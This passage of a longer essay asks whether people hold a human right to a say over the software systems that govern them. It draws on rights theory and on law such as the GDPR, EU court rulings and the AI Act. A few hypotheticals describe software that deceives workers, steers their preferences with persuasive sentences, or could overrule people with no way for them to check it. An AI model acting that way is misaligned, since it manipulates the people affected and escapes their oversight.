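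His case covers only extreme poverty, which he attributes to social relations that other people created or maintain. Extending it to people who deal with software requires a further, fairly short step. Suppose a program turns down a woman's claim for disability benefit. She has a right to social security, but she can't assert it if she doesn't know that a program made the decision, what the grounds were, or where to appeal. As with poverty, other people created the obstacle. But the narrow right can't help someone who has no other right to assert. If the workers aren't already entitled to a say over the heating target, teaching them their rights won't give them one.

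A more cautious option is to do without a right to empowerment and rely on negative rights, which protect people from interference. Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, propose that every civilian AI system be required to respect core negative rights, such as the rights to life, property and freedom from torture. They leave out positive rights, which entitle people to be given something, such as schooling, partly because they see no reason why every AI system should have to provide health care or pensions, and partly because governments agree more readily about negative rights. They want a minimum that countries with different moralities could all accept, and they say explicitly that they are not making a moral argument for human rights.

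Software can take a lot of control away from people without crossing these lines. An energy monitor that fixes the office at 18 degrees doesn't injure anyone or damage their property. Bajgar and Horenovsky are open to adding new rights once there is consensus, and they mention a proposed right to mental security, which would include not being lied to by AI systems. That right would protect a worker whose software deceives her about her colleagues' comfort, but not one whose software steers her with true statements.

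They also point out that many positive rights have a negative side. A right to health care, for example, includes a right that nobody obstruct one's access to it. One could treat empowerment the same way and forbid software to remove control that people already have. However, this would not help people who never had control, and it might not have protected the workers in the shared office, who agreed to each small transfer of control to the software.

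### Whether the reasons for human rights extend to empowerment

Philosophers disagree about what makes something a human right. James Griffin based human rights on *normative agency*, people's ability to form and pursue their own conceptions of a worthwhile life. Software can interfere with both parts of this ability. A driver who learns his shifts from an app at midnight can't plan an evening class, let alone a career. A worker whose software has learned which sentences persuade her may not be forming her own view. But most arrangements affect normative agency less than these do. Someone who loses every vote about the heating can still decide how she wants to live and act on that decision.

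Griffin also treats agency as a threshold, so competent adults above it all have the same rights, even if some are far more capable than others. A right based on this would guarantee a minimum of control over whatever shapes a person's life, but it wouldn't explain why five workers should have equal votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about discrimination, which is unfair even when it doesn't hinder its victims. So an equal say needs a premise about fairness. *Human Dignity, Human Rights, and Political Regimes* (Howard-Hassmann and Donnelly, 1986) derives the whole Universal Declaration of Human Rights from Ronald Dworkin's principle that a government must treat its people with equal concern and respect. Howard-Hassmann and Donnelly think equal respect implies democratic control of the state. But the principle is about governments, not employers, and many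 people who want equal votes in elections don't expect them at work.

Joseph Raz held that a person has a right when an interest of hers, meaning some aspect of her well-being, is a sufficient reason to place others under a duty. John Tasioulas built a theory of human rights on this idea, using interests that all human beings share and taking into account the burden on those who would have the duties. Raz denied that there is a right to personal autonomy, because an autonomous life requires a society that offers worthwhile options, and he thought one person's interest couldn't justify making everyone else provide such a society. The broad right to empowerment seems open to the same objection. It is easier to justify a duty that requires only those who run a particular arrangement to give its members a say in it.

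It also matters which interest the right would protect. In *Human Rights, Human Dignity, and Power*, Gilabert argues that power is useful because people who have it can stop others from dominating or ignoring them. He argues that it also has value in itself, because people are able to judge how they should live together, and a share in the decision publicly recognises that ability. A worker who loses a fair vote still has that recognition, so the interest isn't simply in getting one's way. Gilabert adds that dignity once belonged to nobles, who had power over others, so extending it to everyone suggests giving everyone equal power, without privileges such as slave-holding that can't be universal. He concludes that people have a right to the forms of power they need to secure their human rights. His examples are democratic participation and trade unions, but the reasoning seems to apply equally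 well when a benefits office or an employer hands its decisions to software.

Henry Shue tests a proposed right by asking whether people could enjoy any other right without it. He used this test to defend rights to security and subsistence, since someone who is starving can't make much use of free speech. He also used it to defend a right to participation. A kindly dictator might keep his subjects fed and safe, but Shue denies that they enjoy a right to food or safety, because they have no way to insist on either if the dictator changes his mind. The worker whose software happens to keep his room perfect is in much the same position regarding his comfort.

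Shue's argument supports only a right to a say in the institutions that guarantee people's other rights. People can worship, speak and vote freely without any influence over the thermostat. The narrow right comes closer to being indispensable to other rights, since a person who doesn't know her rights, or has nowhere to claim them, is almost as dependent as the dictator's subjects. But it isn't strictly indispensable, because infants have rights that other people assert for them, an exception Mosayebi allows for.

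Charles Beitz sees human rights as part of an international practice, and doesn't look for a moral foundation of this kind. In that practice, a government's failure to protect certain urgent interests gives outsiders a reason for concern, and sometimes for action. The practice already has room for something like the narrow right. Gilabert notes that the Vienna Declaration, which a UN conference adopted in 1993, calls for people to participate actively in realising their rights. The broad right fits less well, since it would also cover minor matters like control of an office thermostat, which the UN is unlikely to investigate. The UN would be more likely to investigate a government that let software cut off people's benefits without reasons or appeal. But a right may not need an international role to be a human right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an asteroid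 that leaves New Zealand as the only state on Earth. No international practice would remain, but New Zealanders would presumably still have human rights.

So the narrow right does well on all four accounts, provided that Mosayebi's argument extends beyond poverty, but none of them fully supports the broad right. Together they make a reasonable case for a right in between, which would give people an effective say in the arrangements that their other rights, or the general course of their lives, depend on. A benefits system would qualify, and so would the software that sets a driver's shifts and pay. Office heating probably wouldn't, unless the cold was making people ill. It still shows how people lose control, but it affects too little of anyone's life for the loss to be a human rights violation.

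### Objections

"Empowerment" is a loose word. Mosayebi reports complaints that the World Bank used it without a clear meaning, and that institutions used it to legitimise top-down policies they already had. Partly for this reason, he limits his own proposed right to the assertion of human rights. Someone who wants a broader right can reply that all human rights are abstract on paper and that courts make them precise case by case. Bajgar and Horenovsky rely heavily on this process. For them, conduct complies with human rights exactly when a designated system of adjudication would judge that it does, and future AI systems would learn to predict those judgments. But judges need a standard to apply, and they would struggle to rule on whether a driver is empowered enough. They could much more easily decide whether the driver could see the rules for allocating shifts, propose a change and get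 an answer. A workable right would probably have to be a right to procedures like these.

Some philosophers worry that each new human right devalues the others. Maurice Cranston made this complaint about paid holidays. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several tests that could limit the number of new rights: the right should protect something very important from a common and serious threat, its burdens should be justifiable and no larger than necessary, and most countries should be able to comply. Mosayebi replies that his right makes existing rights usable, since a right to food is "hot air" if nobody can claim it. This is a good answer for the narrow right, but the intermediate right has to pass the tests. It fairly clearly protects something important, at least for benefits and livelihoods. Feasibility shouldn't be a great obstacle either, since communities studied by the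 political scientist Elinor Ostrom had managed shared pastures and irrigation systems under their own rules for generations. Judging how common and serious the threat is requires evidence of how machines are affecting people's control.

Existing rights may already be enough. People have rights to liberty, to free association and to take part in government, and Donnelly and Howard-Hassmann thought that education, a free press and association could together serve as a proxy for political participation. In a country with strong unions, attentive legislators and employers who publish the rules of their software, a separate right might add very little. But existing rights don't always give people influence over the decisions that affect them. The drivers may be free to form a union, but they can't bargain over a scoring rule they don't know about. Voting for a new parliament every few years gives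 them little influence over a rule the company changes every week. The intermediate right would also entitle them to know the rule and have some influence on it, even though the body that sets it isn't a government.

A right to take part could also favour people who have time for meetings. *Self-governing systems* cites a study of participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend public money. A minority with more education, time and connections came to dominate the decisions. The paper also lists as a drawback the mental effort that politics takes from other useful work. But people don't have to exercise a right, and a parent who skips one meeting keeps her claim to be heard at the next. A related worry is that powerful people who empower others stay in charge of the process. Mosayebi replies that the right he defends only enables people to assert their claims, and that they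 then decide whether to do so. He adds that if the only real empowerment were self-empowerment, the powerful would have no responsibility to help. Gilabert thinks people need solidarity as well as power, because everyone depends on others at some point, often without being able to repay them.

The French philosopher Simone Weil questioned whether we should start from rights at all. According to *Self-governing systems*, she considered rights subjective and obligations objective, and thought obligations more fundamental because they arise from needs that every human being has. She thought the most important and least recognised of these was the need for roots, which people grow by taking an active part in a community. A follower of Weil might say we should recognise that the worker's colleagues and employer ought to include her, instead of debating whether she has a right to a say. Pitt and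 his co-authors report this view with apparent sympathy but never reconcile it with their own talk of rights.

Weil's view accounts for something a right to empowerment would leave out, since a court could order an employer to reveal a rule or hold a vote but couldn't make colleagues listen to each other. Still, obligations alone are a poor basis for empowerment in particular. If the employer ought to include the workers but they have no claim to be included, they depend on his conscience for their say, much as the dictator's subjects depend on him for food. A right lets them demand a say when his conscience fails. Weil could still be right about the foundations, since the workers' claim could itself rest on an obligation to meet human needs. Mosayebi's argument allows this too, because he leaves open what the duties ultimately rest on.

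Unless someone has a duty to fulfil it, a right to empowerment is closer to a goal, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a demanding right can combine long-term goals with some steps that are mandatory at once. Deciding who has the duty is harder than usual in the systems Pitt, Mertzani and Ober describe, because no outside authority enforces anything and the software isn't a person who could owe a duty. Bajgar and Horenovsky assign the duties that go with positive rights to the state, and those that go with negative rights to both the state and the organisations that develop AI. Mosayebi treats the duty to empower as an umbrella over many particular duties, which may fall on individuals, organisations or states, and thinks that neither governments nor grassroots movements could fulfil them alone. This is reasonable for extreme poverty, which has many causes, but a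 driver still wouldn't know where to take his complaint. The obvious candidate is whoever can change the rule, but a software supplier may have written the driver's scoring rule, his employer may have chosen the target, and neither may be able to change the system without the other.

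## What would the right require, and from whom?

A driver who objects to the rule that sets his shifts needs to know what he is entitled to before he can work out who owes it. A right to a say could mean that someone has to tell him the rule, that he may switch the app off, that he can get a bad decision reversed, or that he and the other drivers can replace the rule. An employer could grant some of these and still keep most of the control.

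### Claims, liberties, powers and immunities

The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) distinguished four things that people call rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* entry gives examples of each. An employee has a *claim* to her wages because her employer has a duty to pay them. Someone who sits in an empty cinema seat has a *liberty*, or privilege, to do so, which means only that she has no duty not to. A ship's captain has a *power* over a sailor because her order to scrub the deck gives him a new duty. Civil servants have an *immunity* if a new government cannot dismiss them.

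A liberty on its own gives little protection. A worker with no duty to use the heating software does nothing wrong by ignoring it, but her manager may be free to remove the only manual switch. She also needs a claim against him that he leave the switch alone, and an immunity that prevents him from cancelling that claim by rewriting the office policy.

Claims and liberties determine what people must or may do under the present rules. Empowerment is choice and control over the rules themselves, so it depends heavily on powers and immunities, which determine who can change them.

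### What the right would contain

Office heating is usually too minor to be a human rights matter, but it is easier to picture than a benefits system or a driver's shifts, and the same six entitlements would apply to all three.

The workers would have a claim to *understand the system*. Somebody would have to tell them the software's target, who set it and whose preferences the sensors count. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) adds that a community governs itself only if it understands the reasons for the decisions it lives under. Mosayebi would probably ask for more. He gives a leading place among the duties to empower poor people to what the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire called conscientization, or helping people to see the causes of their situation. By that standard, if the landlord chose to minimise energy use because he pays the bill, somebody would have to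 tell the workers his reason as well as the target.

To *refuse or leave* the system, a worker needs a liberty not to use it, a power to end her agreement to it, and a claim that nobody punish her for either. She can't refuse a room temperature that everyone shares, so in the office the right to refuse would mainly cover things like the motion sensor at her desk and the system's file on her preferences.

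The entitlement to *contest decisions* is a power, because her complaint would put somebody under a duty to answer it and, if she is right, to change the result. Whether a human must do this is a separate question. A web form that nobody reads leaves her free to complain but doesn't give her that power. *Self-governing systems* also calls for disciplinary procedures with a route of appeal, and records of compliance that nobody can later deny. She would need both if the software reported her for overriding the heating.

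People mostly hold the power to *help change the rules* as a group. One worker can put a proposal on the agenda, which gives the others a duty to consider it, but only the group can adopt it. The group also needs an immunity, so that the manager can't rewrite the voting procedure the night before a meeting.

Workers can't use these powers for long unless they keep the skills needed to govern, so they need a right to training and practice. In *The Principles of Cyber–Anarcho–Socialism*, Pitt treats civic education as necessary for any democratic group to outlast its members. The right to training wouldn't cover every skill that software replaces. The workers don't need to know how to repair a boiler if they can hire someone who does, but they should be able to read the energy figures, write a rule and set the heating by hand.

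Finally, they need a power to *take back what they have delegated*, and an immunity against anyone else removing that power.

Some of these entitlements appear in earlier work on fairness in the use of data. *Data Justice in Practice* (Leslie, Katell and colleagues, 2022), a guide from the Alan Turing Institute, summarises a framework by Linnet Taylor that includes autonomy in choosing technology and the ability to challenge bias. These are close to the entitlements to refuse and to contest. The framework has no equivalent of a power to change the rules, although the guide adds power and participation to its list of concerns.

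### Who owes what

Human rights lawyers commonly distinguish three duties: to *respect* a right by not taking away what it covers, to *protect* it by stopping others from taking that away, and to *fulfil* it by supplying what people need to enjoy it. The UN committee that called education an empowerment right applies this division to states. In the office, the duties could fall on four parties.

| | Respect | Protect | Fulfil |
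|---|---|---|---|
| The state | Keeps its own software from removing people's say | Makes and enforces rules for employers and developers | Pays for advice, tribunals and civic education |
| The developer | Doesn't change the energy target by remote update | Prevents managers from secretly disabling the manual switch | Builds the switch and explains the target in plain words |
| The employer | Doesn't punish workers who override the heating | Holds the developer to a contract that lets the workers change the target | Provides training and paid time for meetings |
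| The workers | Don't vote to silence a colleague | Watch whoever runs the system for them | Teach newcomers the rules and how to change them |

Giving companies duties to fulfil the right goes beyond the usual view. The UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, from 2011, expect companies to respect human rights and leave most of the rest to states. But a state can't do some of what this right requires, such as showing a new worker where the manual switch is. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Current AI Challenges to the Future(s) of Work*, software increasingly governs workers in nearly every sector. An organisation that governs people this way has taken on some authority over them, and it seems reasonable to attach duties to that authority. Leslie and colleagues likewise give organisations the same guidance whether they produce, buy or use the technology.

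If neither the employer nor the supplier can change the rule that scores the driver without the other, he should be able to complain to the employer, because he already deals with it and it made him subject to the system. The employer can't fairly reply that only the supplier controls the code, since before signing the contract it could have insisted on the power to change the rule. A small firm may lack the bargaining power to do this, so the state would have to place some duties directly on suppliers.

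Mosayebi thinks the proper target of a claim depends partly on who is responsible and partly on which institutions will respond. The driver may need both a union to help him bring his complaint and a law that requires the employer to answer it. In an eco-village with no employer, the members would have the duties in the last two rows, and each member could make claims against the others.

### Handing over control and taking it back

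A person has delegated a decision, rather than lost it, if she can take back control. *Self-governing systems* sets three conditions for legitimate consent to join an association, which can also serve for delegation. Consent must be *informed*, so that she understands what she is committing to and what to expect of others. It must be *meaningful*, in the sense that the association asks for her active participation and gives her something in return. And it must be *revocable*, so that she can withdraw at will. Pitt, Mertzani and Ober say this last condition distinguishes voluntary association from indentured servitude.

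Informed consent to software that learns becomes outdated as the software changes. The workers may agree in October to a program that averages their preferences, and find by March that it has learned who complains and gives those people what they want. A sensible rule would require the software's owner to ask for consent again whenever the program starts to decide something new or to decide on different grounds, but not for every small adjustment.

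People can also keep the formal authority to revoke consent long after they have lost the practical ability to do so. Suppose the employer signs a five-year contract, a builder removes the old dial, and the only person who understood the radiators retires. The workers could vote to take back control of the heating, but they would then have no heat. For their consent to remain revocable, they need a working manual control, someone who can use it, and a switching cost they can afford. An office could check all this by running the heating by hand for one day a year, like a fire drill.

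It also matters whether a delegation continues or lapses by default. Suppose five workers delegate the heating, and two of them never come to meetings. If the delegation continues until a majority of all five ends it, the three who attend must all agree to take control back. If it instead lapses every year unless a majority of all five renews it, all three must agree to extend it. Yearly renewal takes some effort, but it prevents a delegation from becoming permanent through absence.

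Even if all three conditions hold, a worker may have no real choice, because she can withdraw only by resigning. Workplaces therefore need a further condition, that a person can refuse without losing something essential, such as her livelihood.

### Giving up control for good

The owner of a computer can waive her claim that others not use it by lending it to a friend. If she abandons the computer or transfers it to someone else, she loses the claim altogether. A right to empowerment should certainly allow waiver, so a worker who finds meetings tedious could leave decisions about the heating to her colleagues or to software for years. It is harder to say whether she may also give up the power to change her mind and take part again.

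John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody can sell himself into slavery, because we respect people's choices for the sake of their freedom, and selling himself would end that freedom. Robert Nozick thought a free system would permit the sale. The dispute is partly about what rights are for. On the "will theory", a right gives its holder control over someone else's duty and makes her, in H. L. A. Hart's phrase, "a small scale sovereign". A right she could never give up fits this theory badly, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Hillel Steiner has questioned whether such rights are logically possible. The rival "interest theory" accommodates such a right more easily, because a person can have an interest in being unable to sign something away.

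In Hohfeld's terms, if the worker can't give up control for good, she lacks one power, the power to make a delegation permanent. She can still delegate whatever she likes for as long as she likes.

A right to empowerment shouldn't prevent people from making irreversible choices, such as selling a house or having an operation. Each of these choices settles one matter that the person can largely foresee, whereas handing over control permanently puts another party in charge of matters that haven't come up yet. A worker who gives up all say over the heating doesn't know who will own the software in ten years, or whether she will by then have an illness that makes 18 degrees dangerous.

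People can bind themselves for a while and still keep control. The political philosopher Philip Pettit imagines a man who wants to drink less and gives a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard, to be returned only with twenty-four hours' notice. The friend can refuse him tonight, but the man remains in control because he made the arrangement and can end it by tomorrow. An office could similarly require a day's notice before anyone takes control of the cooling back from the software in a heatwave. It could also have a fire system that no individual can override, as long as the group can change the system's rules through a slower procedure.

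The case against giving up control permanently is even stronger for groups. If three of five workers vote to hand over control of the heating forever, they bind the two who objected and everyone who joins later.

### A kind machine that could overrule people

Suppose the heating software keeps the workers comfortable, never deceives them and gives way whenever one of them objects. But it could overrule them, and they couldn't stop it. Their goal-attainment power over the temperature is a full 2 bits, because they always get what they ask for.

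Pettit would say they are still unfree. He understands freedom as *non-domination*, which means not being subject to another's arbitrary power, whether or not the other uses it. His standard example is a slave whose kindly master never interferes. The slave lives as he pleases only because the master lets him, so he has good reason to watch the master's moods. For Pettit, power is arbitrary when the people subject to it don't control how it is used. This is why the friend with the cupboard key doesn't dominate the drinker.

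Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have replied that a person loses freedom only to the extent that interference is probable. On this account, if the master is almost certain never to interfere, the slave loses little freedom to him, and whatever else is wrong with slavery needs a different explanation. The reply seems even stronger for software, which engineers can test far more thoroughly than anyone can test a master's character. Pettit answers that the slave could then make himself freer by flattering the master, because that makes interference less likely. Workers who learned to phrase their requests in whatever way works best with the software would likewise become freer, which is hard to believe. Testing also covers only the present version, and the next update may behave differently.

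Pettit thinks only agents, such as people, companies and states, can dominate someone. Weather can spoil a person's plans without dominating her. Software is harder to classify, because it pursues a target and can undo what the workers do, but isn't a person who could owe them anything. In most offices this hardly matters, since someone can change the target, and that person or company has the arbitrary power. If nobody could change it any more, the software would be a very capable obstacle, and the workers' complaint would be against whoever installed it.

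Whoever gives a machine the power to overrule people on an important matter, and leaves them no way to check it, may already have wronged them, even if the machine treats them well and does them no wrong itself. The wrong is slight if the machine controls heating. It is serious if a program can stop a disabled woman's benefits, even one that has always decided in her favor, because she has to plan her life around favorable treatment that she can't enforce.

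### Help that leaves the decision with the person

The law has dealt before with power meant to benefit the person subject to it. Many countries have let courts appoint a guardian to make decisions for an adult with an intellectual disability or a mental illness, in what the guardian believes to be her best interests. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, instead recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and requires states to give them access to the support they may need to exercise it. A supporter might explain a tenancy agreement in simple words, or interpret the gestures of someone who doesn't speak, but the disabled person still makes the decision.

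The article also requires safeguards to ensure that arrangements respect the person's rights, will and preferences, are free of conflicts of interest and undue influence, apply for the shortest time possible and undergo regular independent review. The UN committee that monitors the convention went further in 2014 and told states to replace guardianship. If nobody can find out what a person wants after serious efforts, the committee says others should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences rather than their own view of her interests. Not every state accepts this. Canada, for instance, reserved the right to keep substitute decision-making in appropriate circumstances.

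Article 12 is a useful precedent because it lets a person who needs help with a decision keep the authority to make it. A worker who can't follow the energy chart should get an explanation and keep her vote. Software could support her well by putting the chart into plain words, working out what each option would cost and helping her draft a proposal. The safeguards also carry over well, especially the rule against conflicts of interest. A program set to minimise the employer's bill would break that rule if it also advised the workers about the heating.

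The analogy also fails in other ways. A disabled person can usually choose and dismiss her supporter, whereas the employer chooses the software. A supporter serves one person's will in matters of her own life, but five people who disagree about the heating have no single will to interpret. The convention also mostly assumes that a person's will exists before she receives help, but software that has learned which sentences persuade her may shape the preferences it then follows. A human supporter can do this too, but a relative or a court can notice and question him, and he doesn't advise thousands of people at once. Support from software would therefore need a safeguard that Article 12 only implies, such as access to advice from someone with no connection to the system.

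### Who rules the group

Workers who take back control from the software still have to decide who among them will hold it. Ober classifies political systems by who rules, and *Self-governing systems* divides this into how many people rule and whose interest they serve. For example, one manager, three senior staff, or everyone by vote could set the temperature, and any of them might act for the common good or for themselves.

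Software can hide who rules. If it carries out a target that all the workers chose, the many still rule. If one worker has the administrator's password and nobody else understands the settings, she rules, however often the others vote. And if the supplier can change the target remotely, the group isn't self-governing. In a chapter of the handbook *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Pitt and colleagues similarly argue that the unchecked rise of Big Tech platforms is steadily disempowering citizens across whole societies.

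The worker with the password is a small example of Robert Michels's iron law of oligarchy. Michels studied European socialist parties, whose members believed in equality but needed full-time officials. The officials gained expertise and control of information, most members were content to leave the work to them, and eventually nobody could easily replace them. Michels thought this happens in all organisations. Pitt, Mertzani and Ober instead treat oligarchy as a manageable threat that members must keep watching for, as they would a threat to their community's security. In the office, the workers could rotate the administrator's job and check now and then whether the people who make the decisions also benefit most from them.

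The power to change the rules needs limits. *Self-governing systems* cites the philosopher Peter Suber's observation that rules which permit unlimited changes to themselves tend towards paradox or inconsistency. A majority could use this power to abolish future votes, or to take the vote away from whoever lost the last one. Each member therefore needs an immunity against the majority on at least these two points. This restricts self-rule only by stopping today's majority from deciding for all later ones.

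It may also be unclear who the members are. The existing members usually decide, which is circular, as Pitt and his co-authors acknowledge. Suppose cleaners arrive at nine in the evening, after the software has turned the heating off because the office staff have left. The rule affects the cleaners more than anyone, but nobody thought to invite them to the meeting. If the right belongs to everyone seriously affected by an arrangement, the cleaners can demand a place without waiting for the staff to offer one.

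Even open meetings can favour some people. *Self-governing systems* cites a study of participatory budgeting in 18 major Polish cities as evidence of domination by a privileged minority. That study, *The problem of low participation in participatory budgeting* (Roszczynska-Kurasinska, Rychwalska and Wróblewska, 2024), found that officials often concentrated on the needs and expectations of the 10 per cent of the population who took part, and so risked neglecting everyone else. This suggests that a minority can gain an advantage without trying to dominate anyone. *Reimagining democracy from the ground up* (2026), a review of a book on public participation, adds that participants tend to be older, well educated and already active in politics, a pattern known as "diploma democracy".

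Participation doesn't always favour privileged people. The political scientist Nils Hertting re-examined a neighbourhood renewal programme that ran in Stockholm from 2003 to 2006. He chose it because it demanded a lot of participants, which made a bias towards privileged residents especially likely. In *Participatory Bias and Participatory Neighborhood Governance* (2023), he found that privileged residents were overrepresented among the recruits, but influence was more even than expected, and poorer participants gained more on some outcomes. Uppsala University's *Does citizen influence always benefit the privileged?* (2025) reports his explanation. Privileged people had other ways to get what they wanted and often came to contribute knowledge. People with less education or a foreign background more often came to improve things for their families, make contacts and learn about politics, and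 they learned partly from the privileged participants. This is one programme in one city, but because bias was especially likely there, the result counts against the idea that a right to take part must mainly serve people who are already powerful.

Hertting was also one of the researchers behind a national survey sent to more than 500 Swedish politicians and planners, and its results were less encouraging. According to Uppsala University's *New Study* (2025), participation in planning was often too vague to be meaningfully linked to greater justice, and it failed to challenge structural inequalities. The two findings are compatible, since people can become better at politics through a process that leaves the larger inequalities in place. *Reimagining democracy from the ground up* identifies a likely reason: many such processes have no real authority over the final decision. In Hohfeld's terms,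 they give people a liberty to speak and perhaps a claim to a hearing, but no power. The cleaners would need a meeting during their paid hours and a vote that binds the employer.

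## How much of this does existing law protect?

In most countries, the cleaners would find little law that entitles them to a binding vote on the heating. But if a lender's software refused one of them a loan, several European laws would help him find out why and challenge the result. Lawmakers have mostly treated automated systems as a source of bad decisions about individuals, and have done much less for people who want the system itself to work differently.

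### A say in public affairs

The *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*, a UN treaty in force since 1976, has 175 parties and contains some of the broadest rights to self-government in international law. Article 1 begins, "All peoples have the right of self-determination." But five office workers or a company's drivers aren't a people in this sense, and even groups with a much stronger claim to be one can't enforce the article through the treaty's complaints procedure. When the chief of the Lubicon Lake Band, a Cree community in Canada, complained about oil and gas development on its land, the UN Human Rights Committee decided in 1990 that an individual can't bring a claim under Article 1, because the right belongs to peoples. He succeeded only under a different article, which protects the culture of minorities.

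Article 25 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives every citizen the right to take part in public affairs, directly or through freely chosen representatives, and to vote in genuine periodic elections. The UN Human Rights Committee reads "public affairs" to include all of public administration, which covers a benefits agency's choice of software but not a private employer's choice of scheduling software. Unlike most rights in the treaty, this one is limited to citizens, so a foreign resident whose benefits depend on that agency's software can't rely on it.

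The Committee has also limited what affected groups can demand. Leaders of the Mi'kmaq, an indigenous people in Canada, had asked for their own seat at constitutional conferences on indigenous rights. In 1991 the Committee accepted that the conferences were public affairs, but held that a directly affected group has no unconditional right to choose how it takes part. If a program turns down a disabled woman's claim, she can vote against the government that bought the program, but Article 25 doesn't entitle her and other claimants to a seat on the body that writes the program's rules.

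### Decisions that no human makes

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, deals with automated decisions more directly. Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on her or affects her in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with her, authorised by EU or national law, or based on her explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let her have a human intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. When it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

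The word "solely" excludes many decisions. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank employee who refuses a loan on an AI system's recommendation. Article 22 doesn't apply unless the employee is just rubber-stamping the recommendation. The article also includes a right to contest decisions, but doesn't specify what a reviewer must consider or when a challenge should succeed. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) repeats an earlier complaint that the regulation "barely articulated" this right.

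Lawyers argued for years over whether the GDPR also contains a right to an explanation. The phrase appears only in recital 71, which is part of the non-binding preamble. The binding articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts the dispute, including Selbst and Powles's 2017 reply that the regulation's rights together required explanation in practice. Two rulings by the EU's highest court have since settled much of the dispute.

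The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, arose after a lender received negative information about a German woman from SCHUFA, a credit agency, and refused her a loan. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its methods in broad terms, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. The German court that heard her case saw that she could be left without an explanation, because SCHUFA wouldn't owe her one if it hadn't decided anything, and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

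The Court of Justice closed this gap. According to Boardman and Lölfing's *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, the court held that an agency that produces a score automatically is itself making an automated decision when lenders rely heavily on that score to enter into, carry out or end contracts. The same reasoning would probably apply to a supplier whose software scores drivers, if the employer follows the scores closely. The driver could then ask the supplier for an explanation, and the supplier couldn't simply send him back to his employer.

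In the second case, an Austrian operator refused a customer a mobile phone contract worth 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated the customer's credit as insufficient. The customer won a final judgment that the agency owed a meaningful explanation. Another Austrian court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the agency had to provide. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because few people could make sense of it. Telling the customer how different data would have changed the result may help. If the agency claims trade secrecy, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs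 the interests on both sides. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

An explanation like this helps a person correct mistakes and perhaps get a better score next time. She might learn that two more years at the same address would have got her the contract. But the agency doesn't have to justify counting her address history, and she gets no say in whether it keeps doing so.

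In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 to let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member state governments seem to have had doubts too. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise draft omitted the change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the GDPR amendments as still under negotiation in August 2026, so the existing Article 22 still applied then.

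### The British alternative

Britain inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and has since largely reversed it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions have applied since February 2026, generally lets organisations make significant decisions with no meaningful human involvement. But they must tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, get a human to intervene and contest the result. A minister can make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement.

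Stricter rules remain for sensitive data, including health data. A British agency that decides a disability claim entirely by software would need either the claimant's explicit consent or a legal or contractual basis together with a substantial public interest. These stricter rules don't cover a driver whose score depends only on punctuality and customer ratings.

The British law therefore removes most of the right to refuse an automated decision but keeps the right to contest one. Under the old rule, the driver already had no right to refuse if his employer could show that automation was necessary for his contract. Otherwise, he has lost a useful protection, because a company that must justify automating a decision at all has a reason to keep people involved. However, the British safeguards cover every significant decision of this kind, whereas the list in Article 22 expressly covers only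 those based on contract or consent.

### High-risk AI in the EU

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts most of its duties on companies that develop or use AI. The strictest apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of these by use, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* names employment, education, law enforcement, migration and essential services among them. Software that assesses claims for public benefits or allocates shifts based on a driver's behaviour would normally be on the list, but an office energy monitor wouldn't be.

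Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay alert to their tendency to over-rely on it. They must also be able to disregard or reverse a result and stop the system safely. Even if overseers can do all this, the organisation that uses the system chooses who they are. In Hohfeld's terms, the overseer has a power to reverse the driver's score, but the driver has no power to make the overseer use it.

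Article 86 lets a person demand an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system and the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain clearly what part the AI system played and the main elements of the decision (European Commission, *Article 86*). This right can apply even when a human made the final decision, so the bank employee who falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR could fall within Article 86. Recital 171 in the preamble, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86*, narrows this a little by referring to decisions based "mainly" on the system's output.

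The Commission's original proposal contained no right to an explanation. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, attributes this to the Commission's confidence that testing, risk management and human oversight would protect people's rights by preventing mistakes. A person who receives a correct decision from a well-tested system may still want to know how it came about, particularly if she objects to the policy behind it. Article 86 also does not apply where another EU law already provides the same right. Borrowers have several such rights, because consumer credit law gives them rights to explanation that resemble those in the GDPR and the AI Act, as *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) observes.

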